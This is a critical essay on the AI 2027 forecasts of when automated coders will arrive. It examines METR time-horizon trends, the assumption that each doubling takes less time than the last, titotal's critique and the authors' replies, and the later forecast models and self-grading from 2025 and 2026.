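| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% (Lifland), 40% (Jurkovic) | Judgement |
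| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | Past price falls, adjusted |
| Pace of algorithmic progress once the coder exists | 8.5 times normal (Lifland), 5.5 times (Jurkovic) | Judgement |

Both forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that doublings would get longer, and the rest of the probability went to constant doublings.

The model first calculates how many months of progress the goal requires at the 2024 pace. It then accounts for AI's help with research by speeding up algorithmic progress as AI gets closer to the goal, from about 1.1 times the 2024 pace to 8.5 times in Lifland's version. Half of all progress in the model comes from algorithms and half from computing power, so total progress ends up at about 4.75 times the 2024 pace. The "constant" doublings therefore also get shorter in calendar time.

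The program runs thousands of simulations, each with inputs drawn from a range. With Lifland's ranges, the median date was August 2027, and 80 percent of the results fell between October 2025 and 2039.

The other method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds months for each remaining gap, such as working in large codebases or without automatic feedback. Lifland, who trusted this method more, got a median of December 2028. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also used it and got 2032.

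### METR's trend and its limits

METR finds an AI system's time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the system's success rate on software tasks of increasing length. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80 percent. It is about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon.

The doubling time depends heavily on the period. It was about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 but about 3.5 months from 2024 on, based on few models. Newer data did not settle the matter quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 26 minutes. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, that is a doubling every 7 months. Measured from the start of April, when the simulations begin, it is a doubling every 5 months or so. (The AI Futures Project gives about 4, but counts 3.2 months between dates that are 4.2 months apart.)

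The longest tasks in METR's set take people about 30 hours, so both forecasters' targets lie far beyond anything METR has measured. The scores of the earliest models come mostly from a separate set of very short tasks. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo adds that METR seems to have used more skilled people to time the longer tasks. Because of how METR fits the curve, a system's horizon can also get shorter when it improves on some tasks. He guesses that these flaws make little difference in practice. He worries more about cost, because longer tasks are much more expensive to build and time. METR might have to give up by 2027, and then nobody could tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or heading for infinity.

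### Doublings that each take 10 percent less time

The shrinking option matters most to the forecast. If the first doubling takes $t_1$ months and each later one takes a fraction $d$ of the time before it, $n$ doublings take

$$T = t_1\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

With $t_1$ at 4.5 and $d$ at 0.9, the total can never exceed 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, however many doublings there are. (This is Solomonoff's series with a milder ratio.) These are the times to various targets, before any speed-up from AI research:

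| Doublings needed | Constant doublings | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Jurkovic's target) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 16 (Lifland's target) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| 30 | 135 months | 43 months |
| Infinitely many | never | 45 months |

Suppose METR had found that the best AI system could handle tasks of only 0.9 seconds instead of 15 minutes. Jurkovic's target would then be 20 doublings away instead of 10. Starting a thousand times lower would delay the forecast by 45 months if every doubling took the same time, but by only about 10 months if each doubling took less time than the last. With shrinking doubling times, the choice of target also matters little: Lifland's is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but the forecast reaches it only 8 months later.

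METR's measurements therefore affect this branch of the forecast almost entirely through one number, the current doubling time. Raising it from 4.5 to 9 months, the top of the range that Lifland and Jurkovic gave, moves the singularity from 45 months away to 90. Lowering the shrinking rate from 10 to 5 percent has the same effect, and raising it to 15 percent moves the singularity to 30 months away. Lifland and Jurkovic did not estimate the 10 percent rate from data, and the April version did not vary it between simulations.

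The AI Futures Project replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also make the first doubling longer than 4.5 months. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker system should take longer over its next one. This is right, and it makes a large difference. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon and each takes 10 percent less time than the last, then a doubling took almost 13 months at 0.9 seconds, and getting from there to 15 minutes took seven years. The lower start therefore adds 84 months to the forecast instead of 10. The reply shows how to use the curve consistently, but it gives no evidence for the 10 percent figure.

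### Why the doublings might shrink

The main argument for shrinking doubling times comes from METR's own researchers. A system that can do everything people can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon. If every doubling takes the same time, the horizon never becomes infinite, so doubling times must shrink at some point before anyone builds such a system. This is a good argument that the trend will bend eventually, if AI gets that far, but it gives no reason to think that the bend began at a horizon of 15 minutes or that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

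They also argue that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning, splitting up a problem, and noticing mistakes. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of these skills, so it should be easier than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, which may take a lot of new specialised knowledge. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly argues that current systems' 50 percent horizons are already growing superexponentially on software tasks with easily checked results, because AI can keep finding and fixing its mistakes. This growth may not extend to work where mistakes are hard to see.

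The recent fall in doubling times was the only empirical argument for superexponential growth, and the authors have since mostly abandoned it. Kokotajlo points out that other benchmarks sped up at about the same time, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. He thinks the speedup more likely came from companies greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same rate.

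Lifland tested the curve against his own intuitions by estimating how much harder some jumps in task length were than others, without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before, and comparing weeks with years implied about 30 percent. He expects substantial shrinking to begin somewhere between weeks and months. If doublings stay at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one working month, and only then start to shrink by 10 percent each, his ten-year target is about 65 months away instead of 37. His May 2025 update allowed for such a delayed start, which added 5 months to the median.

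### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The authors paid titotal 500 dollars for finding errors, and answered in full in December. These were the main points:

| titotal's objection | The authors' reply | Conceded? |
|---|---|---|
| Run backwards, the formula for AI's help implies that AI used to slow research down | A coding error, which had brought the median forward by 9 months | Yes |
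| The model fits past time horizons badly | Mostly the same error; they should have checked, but a few noisy points shouldn't decide the matter | Partly |
| The reasons for shrinking doublings are thin | They explained them poorly, but the option deserves more than 45 percent | Partly |
| The recent speed-up is weak evidence for shrinking | They now rely on the conceptual arguments | Yes |
| The starting horizon hardly affects the date | A lower start needs a longer first doubling | No |
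| The curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never enters the simulation | It informed their judgement, but the RE-Bench part had little point | Mostly |
| The "exponential" option isn't exponential once AI speeds up research | They have clarified the wording | Yes |
| A widely shared graph of the forecast didn't come from the model | A mistake, but less important than titotal thinks | Partly |
| The model is too complicated for so little data | Leaving out important causes would mean adjusting for them by intuition | No |
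| People shouldn't base life decisions on it | Any long-term plan assumes something about when AI will arrive | No |

The coding error shows how a small slip can matter in a model with feedback. Lifland meant algorithmic progress to run at 1.87 times the normal pace halfway to the goal, but the program used 3.06.

With the error fixed, the version with shrinking doubling times fits METR's earlier data well, but the version with a constant 4.5-month doubling time doesn't. The AI 2027 authors attributed the good fit largely to luck, since they hadn't tested it before publishing. The fit is only mild evidence that doubling times are shrinking, because a constant doubling time of about 7 months also describes most of the period. titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to the same data and found that they fit almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, when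 the other gave a horizon of a few months. The AI 2027 authors agreed that many different curves fit the data.

The commentary *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views on how closely a model must match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. A model can reasonably miss some early points, especially ones from a different set of tasks. But a forecaster who excuses a poor match needs other evidence for the curve, and here that evidence was mostly intuition.

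The AI Futures Project argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone" for making decisions. Its example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which pays off only over a long career. Ignoring AI in that decision amounts to assuming that it will arrive late. This is a fair argument for using some forecast rather than none, but it doesn't justify trusting this forecast over a simple extension of METR's trend.

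Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found errors and weaknesses in the model. Correcting them moved Lifland's median for the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent. The largest change in the May update was to account properly for diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months.

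### The model that replaced it

The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025 in which time horizons depend on effective compute, the training compute a company would need to match an AI system using the methods of a fixed year. Effective compute rises when companies buy more chips or find better algorithms. Better algorithms come from coding labour, compute for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Each improvement takes more research effort than the one before. Readers can slow the growth of chip supplies or weaken AI's research taste in the model and see how the forecast changes.

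The first milestone is now an automated coder, which can replace all of a company's programmers. The next is an AI system with the research taste of the best human researcher, and the last is superintelligence. Once people are no longer needed, whether progress accelerates depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's central values, taste improves too slowly, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improves. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get shorter. More chips and better coding speed up progress in either case.

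The old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, using central parameter values and with each doubling taking less time than the last. The new one predicts December 2031. About two years of the difference arise because the new model gives AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated. The old model assumed that if AI doubled researchers' productivity, progress would stay twice as fast forever. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and revised parameters add about a year each. The modelers say these improvements changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. The old model's 80 percent range included 2031, but its central date depended on assumptions they have since dropped.

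Many of the new model's inputs are still guesses, as its authors acknowledge. Nobody has measured how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, and Kokotajlo asks whether it might be one month or 100 years. By assumption, each doubling of the horizon still takes less time than the one before, now about 8 percent less in the central case. When Kokotajlo made the doubling time constant and changed nothing else, his date for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a constant doubling time of about 4 months, it was 2030.

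### Forecasts and grades in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. The table gives each author's median after adjusting for what the models leave out. A superhuman coder is a somewhat harder target than an automated coder.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
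| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

New data caused part of this change. METR had revised its measurements and tested newer models, and the fast trend since 2024 had continued. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and METR's data can't confirm that one year is enough.

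In a later update, the AI Futures Project calls the uncertainty about the required horizon a huge weakness and adds two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. In a simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months.

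Uplift is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but estimates of it vary widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 on average in April 2026. Assuming the same doubling time, an automated coder is 44 months away if uplift is now 1.04 and 13 months away if it is 4.

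All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be, because he chose the parameters for all of them and they share the rest of the model. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. The same update moved their forecasts slightly earlier. It also made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new system before it can use better algorithms. Ord's minimum length for each round of improvement has a similar effect.

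The authors also grade *AI 2027* against events. In April 2026 they estimated that progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the story. The later update put it at 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent of the story's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They consider the story's account of coding in early 2026 very accurate, and its estimate that Chinese AI would be about six months behind roughly right. In the story China's government merges the country's AI projects, but that does not seem to have happened, and a survey measure of public concern with AI has hardly moved. The authors have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research when the story begins, so part of the shortfall in pace existed from the start.

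These grades are useful because the story contains specific predictions that could turn out wrong, but the authors chose the measures and did the grading themselves. The grades are good evidence that the authors foresaw rapid progress in coding. They are much weaker evidence about takeoff, because most of the acceleration in the story comes after the period graded so far.

### How the two models do on each check

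| Check | April 2025 model | AI Futures model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear about what changes | Passed: a precisely defined coding ability | Passed: defined milestones from coding to superintelligence |
| Starting odds from history | Failed: no comparison with how often trends have jumped | Failed: adjusts for unknown errors, but not from past cases |
| States causes | Failed: nothing in the equations makes doublings shrink | Passed: chips, staff, experiments and research taste drive progress |
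| Predicts later data from earlier data | Failed: the authors had not tried it | Undecided: they used past data while building it, so a good fit is not a fresh test |
| Works out the feedback threshold | Failed: largely ignored diminishing returns | Passed: progress can speed up or fizzle out |
| Derives the jump | Failed: the 10 percent rate builds in a singularity | Undecided: derives the takeoff, but still assumes shrinking doublings when it uses time horizons |
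| Measured parameters | Failed: the shrinking rate and the target are guesses | Failed: the target horizon and the growth of research taste are mostly judgement |
| Includes scarce inputs | Failed: left out compute for experiments | Passed: includes compute, staff and training time, though not data |
| Other predictions came true | Undecided: fast progress in coding, but no test of takeoff yet | Undecided: too recent, and coding improved faster than expected in its first months |

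METR's trend could settle part of the last check, but probably not soon. If the 80 percent horizon starts at 15 minutes in April 2025 and doubles every 4.5 months, it reaches 4 hours in October 2026. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, it reaches about 7 hours, and measurement noise could easily hide that difference. By April 2028 the two horizons are 64 hours and about five working years. That gap would be unmistakable, but METR would need tasks far longer than the 30-hour ones it has used. Kokotajlo would prefer a careful study of coding uplift every six months, which would not require anyone to spend years on a single test task.
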